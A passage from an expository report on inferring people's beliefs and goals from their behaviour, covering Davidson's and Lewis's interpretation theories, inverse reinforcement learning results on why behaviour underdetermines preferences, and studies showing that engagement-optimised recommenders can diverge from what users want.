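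He held belief constant with a principle of charity. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, the interpreter assumes that speakers reason more or less logically and believe what the interpreter would believe in their position. If speakers then hold "Gavagai" true when and only when a rabbit is in view, that is evidence of what the sentence means. Quine had already noticed people doing something similar in their own language. When someone answers "Yes and no", listeners assume the question has two senses, rather than that the speaker believes a contradiction.

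Davidson thought that if an interpreter can find no consistency in what someone says and does, there is nothing to interpret. He therefore did not see charity as generosity, or as a hypothesis about how sensible people are. His view shares the partial-frame argument's premise that the standard comes from the observer, but it makes that standard a condition of understanding anyone.

Beliefs and desires are also hard to separate when we explain an action. Suppose a man takes an umbrella to work. He may put the probability of rain at 0.8 and mildly dislike getting wet, so that staying dry in the rain is worth 2 units to him. Or he may put it at only 0.1 but hate getting wet, so that staying dry is worth 16. Either way, the umbrella is worth 1.6 units to him on average (0.8 × 2 or 0.1 × 16), and he will take it if he rates the nuisance of carrying it at less than that.

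An interpreter can't tell which explanation is right by offering the man a bet in which he wins a pound if it rains and loses a pound if it doesn't. Suppose a pound is worth 1 unit to him. If he puts the probability of rain at 0.8, the bet is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and he should accept. If he puts it at 0.1, he should refuse. But the second explanation is also consistent with his accepting if he cares more about everything, including money, when it rains. If all his values are multiplied by 8 when it rains and by 2/9 when it stays dry, the bet is worth 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.6, so he should accept under either explanation.

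The same adjustment works for every choice he could face, because choices in this model depend only on probabilities multiplied by values, and the adjustment leaves each product unchanged. Both explanations also predict the same change in his choices after new evidence, such as a weather forecast, provided they assume he trusts it equally. A formal proof extends a version of this problem to algorithms that infer goals from behaviour.

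A charitable interpreter would favour the first explanation if the man has just heard a forecast of an 80 percent chance of rain. The second also requires him to value a pound 36 times as much in the rain as in the dry, which would be very strange. But the interpreter's judgement relies on a view of what people are like, which the man's choices neither confirm nor refute.

### Karl and the principle of humanity

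An interpreter who always picks the reading that makes a speaker's beliefs true will misread people who have good reasons for being wrong. Richard Grandy gave an example in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass, and he is not a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Taking Paul to mean the man in the garden would make his remark true but wouldn't explain how he knew. Grandy preferred to say that Paul had made an understandable mistake. Under his principle of humanity, interpreters assume that other people's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world in much the same way as their own.

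Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave charity a similar form. David Lewis, an American philosopher, imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole history and how he would behave in other circumstances. He asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He proposed six constraints:

- Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his evidence and training.
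- His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- His meanings fit a convention of speaking truthfully.
- The rules of his language are finite and reasonably simple.
- What he is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes.
- His beliefs and desires are the same whether he states them in his language or an interpreter states them in another.

The first constraint requires an interpreter to attribute to Karl the errors the interpreter would have made with Karl's evidence. Karl's upbringing may also have changed his basic values, for example by teaching him to like raw eel. We have no exact common-sense account of how upbringing does this, so Lewis advised against applying the constraint too strictly. He also thought Davidson relied too heavily on speech. Lewis preferred to infer Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour and evidence first, and then use them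 to work out what his words mean.

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He agreed that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't fix the meanings of their parts, as the three animals illustrate. He also accepted that sometimes no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises are equally good, as may happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he denied that two interpretations could fit all the constraints perfectly and still differ on what someone believes or wants. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show that some constraints were still missing. He openly held this as a matter of faith, and no example could refute it, since he could always add a constraint.

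The umbrella example shows why Lewis needed more than a match between attitudes and choices. The philosopher Edward Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) that Lewis expected such a match to leave several interpretations open. Lewis chose among them using principles of humanity, which rule out, for example, interpreting someone as having a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that the right interpretation of Karl comes from the scheme that works best for his kind, even if another scheme would fit Karl himself better. He compared Karl to a faulty calculator, whose internal state still counts as storing a certain number because the same state stores that number in other calculators of the same model. If Lewis is right, what an unusual person believes depends partly on which group they belong to. Lewis conceded that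 the relevant group may be unclear, and that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate where this leads to conflicting interpretations.

### Celsius and Fahrenheit

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that when several schemes interpret a person equally well, there is no more reason to prefer one than to prefer Fahrenheit to Celsius. A forecaster who gives the temperature as 20°C leaves nothing out by not calling it 68°F. Davidson concluded that meaning is the structure all the successful schemes have in common, whereas Quine had concluded that there is no fact about what people mean. Davidson's view offers a reply to critics who say that an interpreter who picks one scheme is imposing it on the person.

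The comparison also shows how a frame can mislead. The number doubles from 10°C to 20°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50 and 68, so the doubling comes from the scale. The rise from 10°C to 20°C, however, equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C on both scales. A report in Celsius is accurate, but it would be wrong to add that the weather is twice as warm.

Davidson's reply is convincing for the three animals, because an exact rule converts each scheme into the other. It is less obviously right about the umbrella, because whether the man expects rain seems to be a fact about him, not a choice of units. If he tells his wife it will probably rain, and has no reason to deceive her, that favours the first explanation. An interpreter who had chosen the second would have made an ordinary mistake, which more listening could correct. If nothing about the man favoured either explanation, it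 would be hard to say what an interpreter who chose one of them had got wrong.

### Gadamer and Hirsch

People who interpret texts face the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* notes that Davidson's work has become connected with hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that understanding is made possible by prior assumptions, which he called prejudices in the old sense of judgements made in advance. Someone who opens a letter expects it to make sense and tell them something true. That expectation lets them notice when a passage doesn't fit and revise their first idea of what the letter is about. This is close to Davidson's charity, but Gadamer also held that a text's meaning goes beyond what its author had in mind, because readers in each period bring new questions to it.

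The American critic E. D. Hirsch replied in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that this leaves no standard by which one reading can be more correct than another. He held that a text means what its author meant by it, and that this stays fixed. What changes is its significance, or how it relates to a reader's own life and times. (An author's intention, in this debate, is what the author meant by the words, not a plan of action.)

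One of Hirsch's examples was a short poem by Wordsworth about a dead woman who now turns with the earth among rocks, stones and trees. Cleanth Brooks read it as expressing the speaker's horror at her lifelessness, while F. W. Bateson found consolation in her becoming part of nature. Hirsch thought the words allowed both readings, but he considered Bateson's more probable because Wordsworth regarded rocks and trees as alive when he wrote it. In Hirsch's account, readers also begin with assumptions, but they test them against what they know about the author.

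Hirsch's standard is better for reflecting a living person, though Gadamer may be right about poems that people read for centuries. When the woman says that she sat in the garden instead of ringing her sister, her friend may conclude that the family needs a babysitter. That can be true and useful without being what she meant, and she can correct a friend who mistakes it for her meaning. But Gadamer accurately describes how the friend came to understand her, since the friend needed assumptions about sisters, children and quiet evenings to make any sense of the remark.

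An interpreter can therefore need a frame and still get the person right. But charity can lead them to fill gaps in their knowledge with their own beliefs and values. A friend who would have felt guilty about the missed call is likely to hear guilt in her story. The friend can find out that she felt none only by treating the guilt as a guess and asking her.

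## An algorithm that infers goals from behaviour

The man with the umbrella could have made the same choices with quite different beliefs and desires. A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do. Researchers in the field have proved a good deal about what behaviour can and can't reveal.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides how to score a task and a program learns by trial and error to get a high score. Chess is easy to score, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but scrambling an egg is much harder. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of someone scrambling eggs and looks for a score that would explain what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work and an older tradition in economics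 that uses nearly the same mathematics. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a program that only has to imitate someone can use any score that produces good imitations, even a wrong one. But a program meant to serve the person needs a score that captures what they actually want.

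### States, actions, rewards and planners

A state is a situation a person can be in, and an action is something they can do there. A policy specifies which action the person takes in each state. A reward function describes what the person wants by assigning a number, here between −1 and 1, to each action in each state. A planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes the person's biases and mistakes as well as their good sense. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

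Suppose a man called Sam eats a slice of cake every evening, though he could leave it. Every morning his wife asks about it, and he says "I regret it" when he could say "I'm glad". Most people would conclude that Sam would rather not eat cake but gives in to temptation. A more suspicious observer might think that he enjoys the cake and claims to regret it because his wife worries about his health.

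Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine a person's goals. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that one possible planner produces Sam's policy whatever reward function it receives. Even if Sam wanted above all to leave the cake and say he was glad, that planner would have him eat it and say he regretted it.

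They also described three explanations that fit any policy. They call these degenerate because we learn nothing about the person from them. The table applies them to Sam.

| Planner | Eat | Leave | "I regret it" | "I'm glad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: eats and says "I regret it" whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

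To prove that they always fit, let π(*s*) be the action a person takes in state *s*, and let *R*π be a reward function that gives 1 to π(*s*) in each state and 0 to every other action.

- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest reward. In each state that is π(*s*), the only action with a reward of 1, so the planner produces π.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward. Under −*R*π, the action π(*s*) has a reward of −1 and all others have 0, so this planner also produces π.
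- The indifferent planner produces π from every reward function, including one that is zero everywhere.

One of these explanations is that Sam wants to do exactly what he does, including saying that he regrets it. Another is that he always does what he least wants, and the third is that he wants nothing. All three predict his behaviour perfectly, so no predictive test can separate them.

The observer learns little from watching Sam, as counting the possibilities shows. Suppose a reward function specifies only which of the two actions is better in each of Sam's two states. There are four such reward functions and four policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For any one reward function, 64 of them produce Sam's actual policy. Watching Sam therefore rules out three quarters of the planners for every reward function, so an observer who began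 by treating all combinations of planner and reward function as equally likely would still consider all four reward functions equally likely.

### How badly an assistant could do

An assistant that acts on the wrong reward function may do real harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm with a bound from Everitt and colleagues on the difference between the total reward an assistant achieves and the most it could have achieved. The technical name for this difference is regret, but this report calls it the shortfall to avoid confusion with the emotion.

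Let *V* be the total reward that the assistant's policy earns under a reward function *R*, and let *B* and *W* be the best and worst totals that any policy could earn. The shortfall is *B* − *V*. If the true reward function is −*R* instead, all totals change sign, the best possible total becomes −*W*, and the shortfall is *V* − *W*. The two shortfalls add up to *B* − *W*, so at least one of them is half of *B* − *W* or more. If *R* is chosen to make *B* − *W* as large as possible, then whatever the assistant does, either *R* or −*R* gives it a shortfall of at least half the largest one possible.

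Suppose the assistant can either buy Sam a cake or throw his cake away, and one of these is worth 1 to him and the other −1. If it always buys cake, its shortfall could be 2. If it tosses a coin, its average shortfall is 1 in either case, and no other policy guarantees a smaller one. An assistant that knew everything about Sam's behaviour but assumed nothing about his planner could therefore guarantee no more than a coin toss would, though it might still serve him perfectly if it guessed well.

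### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann examined whether this preference would rule out the strange explanations of Sam's behaviour. They measured an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But the degenerate explanations are barely longer than that program. The greedy one needs only the policy, a rule that gives a reward of 1 to the policy's chosen action, and an instruction to take the action with the highest reward. A realistic explanation would also have to include how strongly cake tempts Sam, how much more it tempts him when he is tired, and how strong all his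 other biases are. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than degenerate ones.

They can show without the conjecture that a realistic explanation has a rival with the opposite goals. In one realistic explanation, Sam would rather leave the cake and tell the truth about it. Its rival reverses the sign of every reward, and has the planner reverse all the signs back before it does anything else. The reversals cancel out, so the rival predicts the same behaviour, and it is only slightly longer. But it implies that Sam would rather eat the cake and say he was glad, so an assistant that accepted it would buy him more cake.

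Being "only slightly longer" may still matter. In the usual method of favouring simple explanations, each additional bit in a program halves the explanation's initial probability, so a reversal that added ten bits would make the rival 1,024 times less likely. But the number of bits depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic instruction is to take the lowest number, the rival could be shorter. Someone could even design a language in which the correct explanation is the single symbol 0 and all the others are extremely long. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, but this constant can be as large as we like.

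Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to languages they consider reasonable, in which a few operations, such as reversing signs, have short programs. A language outside this limit could make realistic explanations short, but nothing in Sam's behaviour favours such a language, so choosing it would add an assumption about what people are like. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

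### What the observer has to add

More observation can't solve the problem, because the observer in this argument already knows what Sam would do in every state. The observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Davidson's principle of charity is one example. People usually agree in their judgements of one another, so they must share many of these assumptions, which is presumably why nobody thinks Sam is trying to do what he least wants.

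An obvious assumption is that Sam means what he says, but the formal argument treats his remark as one more action, which he might simply like performing. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that people's own assessments can settle the matter. The order of survey questions can change what people say about their values, participants in one experiment changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and people are poor at noticing their own biases. These are good reasons to ask Sam more than once and in different ways, but they don't make his answers worthless. The endorsement test therefore makes its own normative assumption, that what people accept on reflection is good evidence of what they want.

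Another source of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and stays in, although Bob is betting very confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he is ahead. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, we could read her code and see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would help only if the variable labelled "cards" actually stood for the cards, and it is even harder to establish what a process in a human brain stands for. Chomsky's reply to Quine has the same strength and difficulty.

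Influence can also leave behaviour open to more than one explanation. Suppose an app shows Sam photographs of cake every afternoon, and he begins to eat two slices. He may want more cake on days when he has seen photographs, or his wants may be unchanged and the photographs lead him to act against them. His behaviour fits both explanations, so an observer needs an assumption about Sam to tell whether the app is serving him well or manipulating him.

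### Ambiguity that a new situation can remove

Even an observer who knows the planner usually can't determine the reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this partial identifiability, meaning that the behaviour rules out some reward functions but leaves more than one possible. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best.

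A more important ambiguity is which part of an activity is rewarding. Suppose a woman takes the train to the seaside every Friday. She may enjoy the journey, so that boarding is worth 1 to her and being at the sea 0, or the values may be the other way round. Ignoring any discount for delay, the trip is worth 1 in total either way, so we would expect her to go in both cases. Moving reward like this between an action and the state it leads to is called potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, in a standard model of choice with known consequences and discounting, this ambiguity remains however much data the observer collects.

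But if the railway company sends the Friday train to an inland town, a woman who enjoys the journey will still board, while one who wants the sea will stay at home. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. The proof requires the observer to know the person's planner. If the planner could be anything, the indifferent one would fit the woman's behaviour in both environments, leaving her reward function as uncertain as before.

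### How wrong the model of behaviour can be

In practice, researchers assume a particular planner. The simplest assumption is that people always do what is best for them. The Boltzmann model instead assumes that people make mistakes, but that they make mistakes that lose more reward less often. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward a person can expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. The model makes the probability of *a* proportional to e^(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)). The number β measures how closely the person follows the rewards. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best action.

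No real person behaves exactly like this, so Skalse and Abate asked how wrong the model can be before it leads to false conclusions. They call such an error misspecification. One of their theorems gives an exact condition. Suppose the observer has unlimited data, assumes the Boltzmann model, and wants a reward function that recommends the same best actions as the true one. The model guarantees this if and only if the person's real planner has two properties, whatever the person's rewards are:

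- In every state, the person takes every action with a probability above zero.
- In every state, the actions the person takes most often are exactly those with the highest *Q*.

Skalse and Abate think that most sensible algorithms could do without the first property, since they would treat an action that never occurs as very rare. The second property is essential. Suppose Sam would be better off leaving the cake, and he leaves it on 60 percent of evenings and gives in on the rest. The model correctly infers that leaving it is better, though the size of the inferred difference, ln(0.6/0.4)/β or about 0.41/β, may be wrong. If he gives in on 60 percent of evenings, the model infers the same difference in favour of eating. The Boltzmann model therefore still infers the right preference when someone occasionally gives in to a weakness of any kind, but it infers a preference for the worse option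 when giving in is a settled habit.

An observer often needs to know more than which action is best, for example to compare risky options. Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model gets the whole ranking of policies right only if it is correct in everything except β. Suppose soup, salad and pie are worth 6, 3 and 1 to someone at a canteen, who chooses in proportion to value and so has soup on 60 percent of days, salad on 30 percent and pie on 10 percent. With β set to 1, the model infers values of ln 6, ln 3 and ln 1, or about 1.79, 1.10 and 0, which puts the dishes in the right order. But the person would prefer a coin toss between soup and pie, worth 3.5 on average, to salad, worth 3. The model would choose the salad, because it values the toss at 0.90 and salad at 1.10.

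The assumption that people always choose what is best tolerates no error of this kind. All the standard models also lose their guarantees if the observer is wrong about what actions lead to or how heavily the person discounts the future. Suppose the cake gives Sam pleasure worth 1 tonight and a stomach ache worth −1.5 tomorrow, and he counts tomorrow at half its value. Eating is worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to him, so he eats. An observer who assumes that he counts tomorrow at 90 percent would have to conclude that the ache is no worse than −1.11. These results are about getting exactly the right answer, so they don't show how much harm a small error in the assumptions can do.

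### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's planners from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions behind the approach. One is that the planner is close to the Boltzmann model, so the algorithm can start from that model and adjust it to fit the behaviour. The other is that the algorithm can first study the planner on tasks whose rewards it already knows. For example, it might watch Sam play a card game for points, find that he takes small gains too early, and allow for this when it interprets what he does with the cake.

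Each version adds something that watching Sam eat cake could not supply, so this doesn't refute the theorem. The card game helps only if Sam plans his evenings the way he plays cards. But that is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality, and Armstrong and Mindermann considered the work a promising start. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues themselves found significant practical difficulties.

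An observer who knows a person's biases can learn more about what that person wants than if the person were perfectly rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person choosing between two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, which reveals nothing about which they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) reports experiments in which inference from a biased person worked better than inference from a rational one, provided the bias was modelled correctly. Treating a systematic bias as random error worked significantly worse.

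Inconsistent choices don't always come from bias. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who has to choose between options she can't compare. She might pick a job near her parents one day and a job abroad the next, because neither seems better. An algorithm that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat these choices as irrational. Recording that she has no ranking of the two jobs would be more faithful.

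### People who are still learning what they want

The results so far assume that the person's policy stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still discovering their tastes, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The viewer learns how much they enjoyed each film, but the observer sees only which films they chose.

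Suppose first that the viewer's average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then keep track of the favourite by guessing that the last genre chosen is the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total shortfall from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the viewer's own. But the observer can't be sure of learning anything else. If the viewer watches only thrillers from the start, they may like all genres equally or like nothing but thrillers. Any estimate of their tastes will be far off in at least one of these cases, however many thrillers they watch.

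A stronger guarantee holds under the stronger assumption that the viewer follows the Boltzmann model, using their current estimates of how much they enjoy each genre, and that these estimates approach the truth. The viewer then keeps choosing less-loved genres occasionally, and how often they do so shows how the genres compare. The observer estimates the rewards from the logarithm of each genre's share of the choices so far. If the viewer's total error in estimating their own tastes grows no faster than √*T* over *T* films, the observer's total error grows no faster than about √(*T* log *T*). The observer's average error therefore shrinks towards zero, and the viewer's early experiments gradually lose their influence. The guarantee also requires that the observer know β and fix the overall level of the rewards, and that every genre keep a reasonable chance of being chosen.

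These guarantees fit the film viewer better than they fit Sam. If Sam would be better off without cake, his shortfall is the same every evening, so the first assumption is false. The second would hold only if, once he had learned what he wanted, he left the cake more often than he ate it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that even the Boltzmann learner is unrealistic, because it requires people to eventually estimate their rewards perfectly.

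### Beliefs and rewards together

Sam may also be wrong about the cake. If he thinks it is sugar-free, an observer who assumes he knows the recipe will conclude that he doesn't care about sugar. Rawat and Rust explain that, without further assumptions, behaviour can't reveal a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting together.

This is because behaviour provides fewer numbers than the explanation needs. With two states and two actions, behaviour provides only two, the probability of each of Sam's habits. The explanation needs nine: four rewards, four beliefs about what each action leads to and one discount rate. A good fit doesn't show that the observer has found the right nine. In the standard model, an observer can always fit the behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wants, by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, much as the greedy explanation did.

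Researchers make the problem solvable by fixing some of the numbers in advance:

| Assumption | What the observer can then recover | How it might fail for Sam |
|---|---|---|
| His beliefs match what really happens, and his discount rate and the reward for one action in each state are known | All the other rewards | He thinks the cake is sugar-free, or going without it feels worse than assumed |
| His rewards are known, and his beliefs follow a simple pattern | His beliefs | Nobody knows his rewards for eating cake |
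| His rewards stay the same in two sufficiently different environments, and his beliefs and discount rate are known | His rewards, up to a constant | Moving to a house without cake changes his tastes |

Professional tennis is one of the few settings where it is reasonable to treat the rewards as known, since a server wants to win the game. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues that used this assumption to estimate what servers believe about their chances when they serve in different directions. The study attributed the servers' poor choices to mistaken beliefs. In Sam's evenings, the rewards can't be treated as known in this way.

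Recent methods still mostly fix one part of their model of a person in order to infer another. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers the limits of a person's memory from their mistakes, but assumes that the person and the observer both know how the world works. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers the rewards of several interacting individuals, first estimates their beliefs from behaviour and leaves inferring beliefs and rewards jointly to future work. A review of travel research, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), warns that an inferred reward can include the effects of factors the observer left out. If the last bus leaves before a nurse's shift ends, a model that omits the timetable may infer that the nurse dislikes buses.

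Still, an observer doesn't always need to resolve the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits. Whether the woman who takes the Friday train enjoys the journey or the sea, the trip is worth 1 to her, so she will stop going if the fare rises by more than that. A railway company can predict this without knowing which she enjoys, but it has to ask her why she travels if it wants to predict what she will do when the line moves.

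## A recommender that learns from clicks

A recommender system mostly has to rely on what people do, because they rarely say what they want. At the music service Deezer, most feedback is implicit, meaning that the company infers it from what users do. Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) explains that listening to a song counts as positive feedback and skipping it, usually within 30 seconds, counts as negative.

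A common way to turn such records into a user model is to give each listener and each song a short row of numbers. To predict whether a listener will play a song, the system multiplies the two rows number by number and adds up the results. If the listener's row is (0.9, 0.2) and the song's is (0.8, 0.1), the score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The system adjusts all the rows until songs that people played tend to score high and songs that they skipped tend to score low. Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for, though the first might end up high for listeners who like jazz.

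Social media platforms often predict several actions at once. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them in each of ten ways, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

The frame here is the list of actions the platform records, without the reasons for them. Someone may skip a favourite song because they have already heard it twice that morning, or reply to a post because it made them furious. The record also doesn't show how they would have responded to songs the system never offered, or what they had meant to do with the evening instead. Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, report an earlier field experiment in which users who showed an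 interest in body positivity got more suggestions about losing weight. Both topics concern bodies, but many people look for body positivity to get away from content about weight loss.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform that wants only what is good for its users can still harm them if it assumes that they want whatever they consume. This harm doesn't depend on the motive that critics often blame for bad recommendations, which is profiting from people's attention. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

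Suppose that Sam, who eats cake every evening and says every morning that he regrets it, also watches short baking videos in bed. In the model, two selves share control of his phone:

- The reflective self gets a value *v* on average from each video until it has had enough, and nothing after that. After each video, the probability that it would still gain from another is *q*.
- The impulsive self responds only to the video in front of it. With probability *p*, a video hooks Sam and he goes straight on to the next one without deciding anything.

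With every video, Sam also gives up *W*, the value of what he could otherwise do with the time, such as sleep. His reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing how the evening is likely to go.

Sam's session has two stages. In the first, he still wants to watch. He sees one video for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, which makes 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. Each has a net value of *v* − *W*. In the second stage he has had enough but may not be able to stop. The last video he wanted hooks him with probability *p*, the next may hook him again, and the expected number of extra videos is *p* + *p*² + … = *p*/(1 − *p*). Each of these costs him *W* and gives the reflective self nothing. Adding the stages gives the two formulas in the paper:

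- expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected net utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* · *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the second formula gives a negative number, Sam stays away, and both his session length and his utility are zero. The table shows what happens with *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9 as the platform finds videos that are harder to stop watching.

| Chance that a video hooks Sam (*p*) | Videos per session | Net utility |
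|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.909) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 29 if he came | −9 if he came |

Engineers who track only session length would see steady progress from 10 videos to 20. At 20, Sam gets nothing out of the app, and he quits if they make the videos any more gripping. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever *p* is the only thing a platform can change, the value that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of zero.

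More data on session lengths wouldn't help the engineers. If *v* = 3, a user with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8 wants 10 videos on average and watches 4 more, gaining 2 × 10 − 4 = 16 from a session. A user with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.9 wants 5 and watches 9 more, gaining only 2 × 5 − 9 = 1. Yet both watch 14 on average, and every session length is equally likely for both, because swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the distribution of the total. The behaviour fits both accounts equally well, as it did with the greedy and anti-greedy explanations of Sam's cake.

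Here, though, the platform could tell them apart by asking Sam how many videos he meant to watch. If he says 10 but watched 19, the nine extra videos imply that *p*/(1 − *p*) = 9, so *p* = 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using such surveys to find out how hard it is to stop viewing a platform's content. They don't recommend simply minimising unwanted time, since it is also zero for a user who never visits.

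### When more engagement does mean more benefit

Engagement is a good guide under some conditions. If *p* is zero, Sam watches only as long as he wants to, and improving the videos so that both *v* and *q* rise will lengthen his sessions and benefit him more.

Gripping videos may also be better videos. Suppose that *v* = 2 + *p*, with *W* and *q* as in the table. Raising *p* from 0 to about 0.68 then increases Sam's utility from 10 to 14.7, because he gains more from the videos he wants than he loses on the extra ones. Beyond that, engagement keeps rising but his utility falls, reaching zero at a *p* of about 0.95, when he is watching between 29 and 30 videos.

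Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial in only two ways. It may be harder to put down, or it may hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen even when *p* is zero and there is no impulsive self. For example, a good set of baking lessons with *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.8 takes 5 videos on average and is worth 10 to Sam, while a padded set with *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9 takes 10 videos and is worth 5.

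If all content has nearly the same value and none of it is very gripping, users lose little when the system maximises engagement. For example, if every video is worth 2 and *p* never exceeds 0.05, Sam loses at most about 0.1, a tenth of what he gains from one video he wants. Whether a real platform meets these conditions is an empirical question.

### Comparing feeds with what users say

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with 806 people in the United States. For each person, they collected the top ten tweets in the ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

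People rated the tweets that the algorithm chose slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political choices lower (by 0.18). Its choices also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. The ranking therefore did well on a predictive test but, at least for politics, did badly on something close to an endorsement test.

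These differences are modest, and the study has limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged each tweet in a survey instead of scrolling past most of them. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's effect, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked timeline has already shown them.

A later study of the same platform, now called X, had similar results. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 users about 19 values from a standard scale, including humility and hedonism. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. People engaged more with posts they disagreed with, and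 the system treated that engagement as interest, so its model of users is distorted as well as incomplete.

### People don't rate the same film the same way twice

Users' stated preferences are an imperfect standard too. When people rate the same films more than once, their ratings typically differ by 0.56 to 0.82 stars (root-mean-square). Some may have changed their minds, but much of the difference seems to be noise. Ratings can also shift if the site shows its own prediction first.

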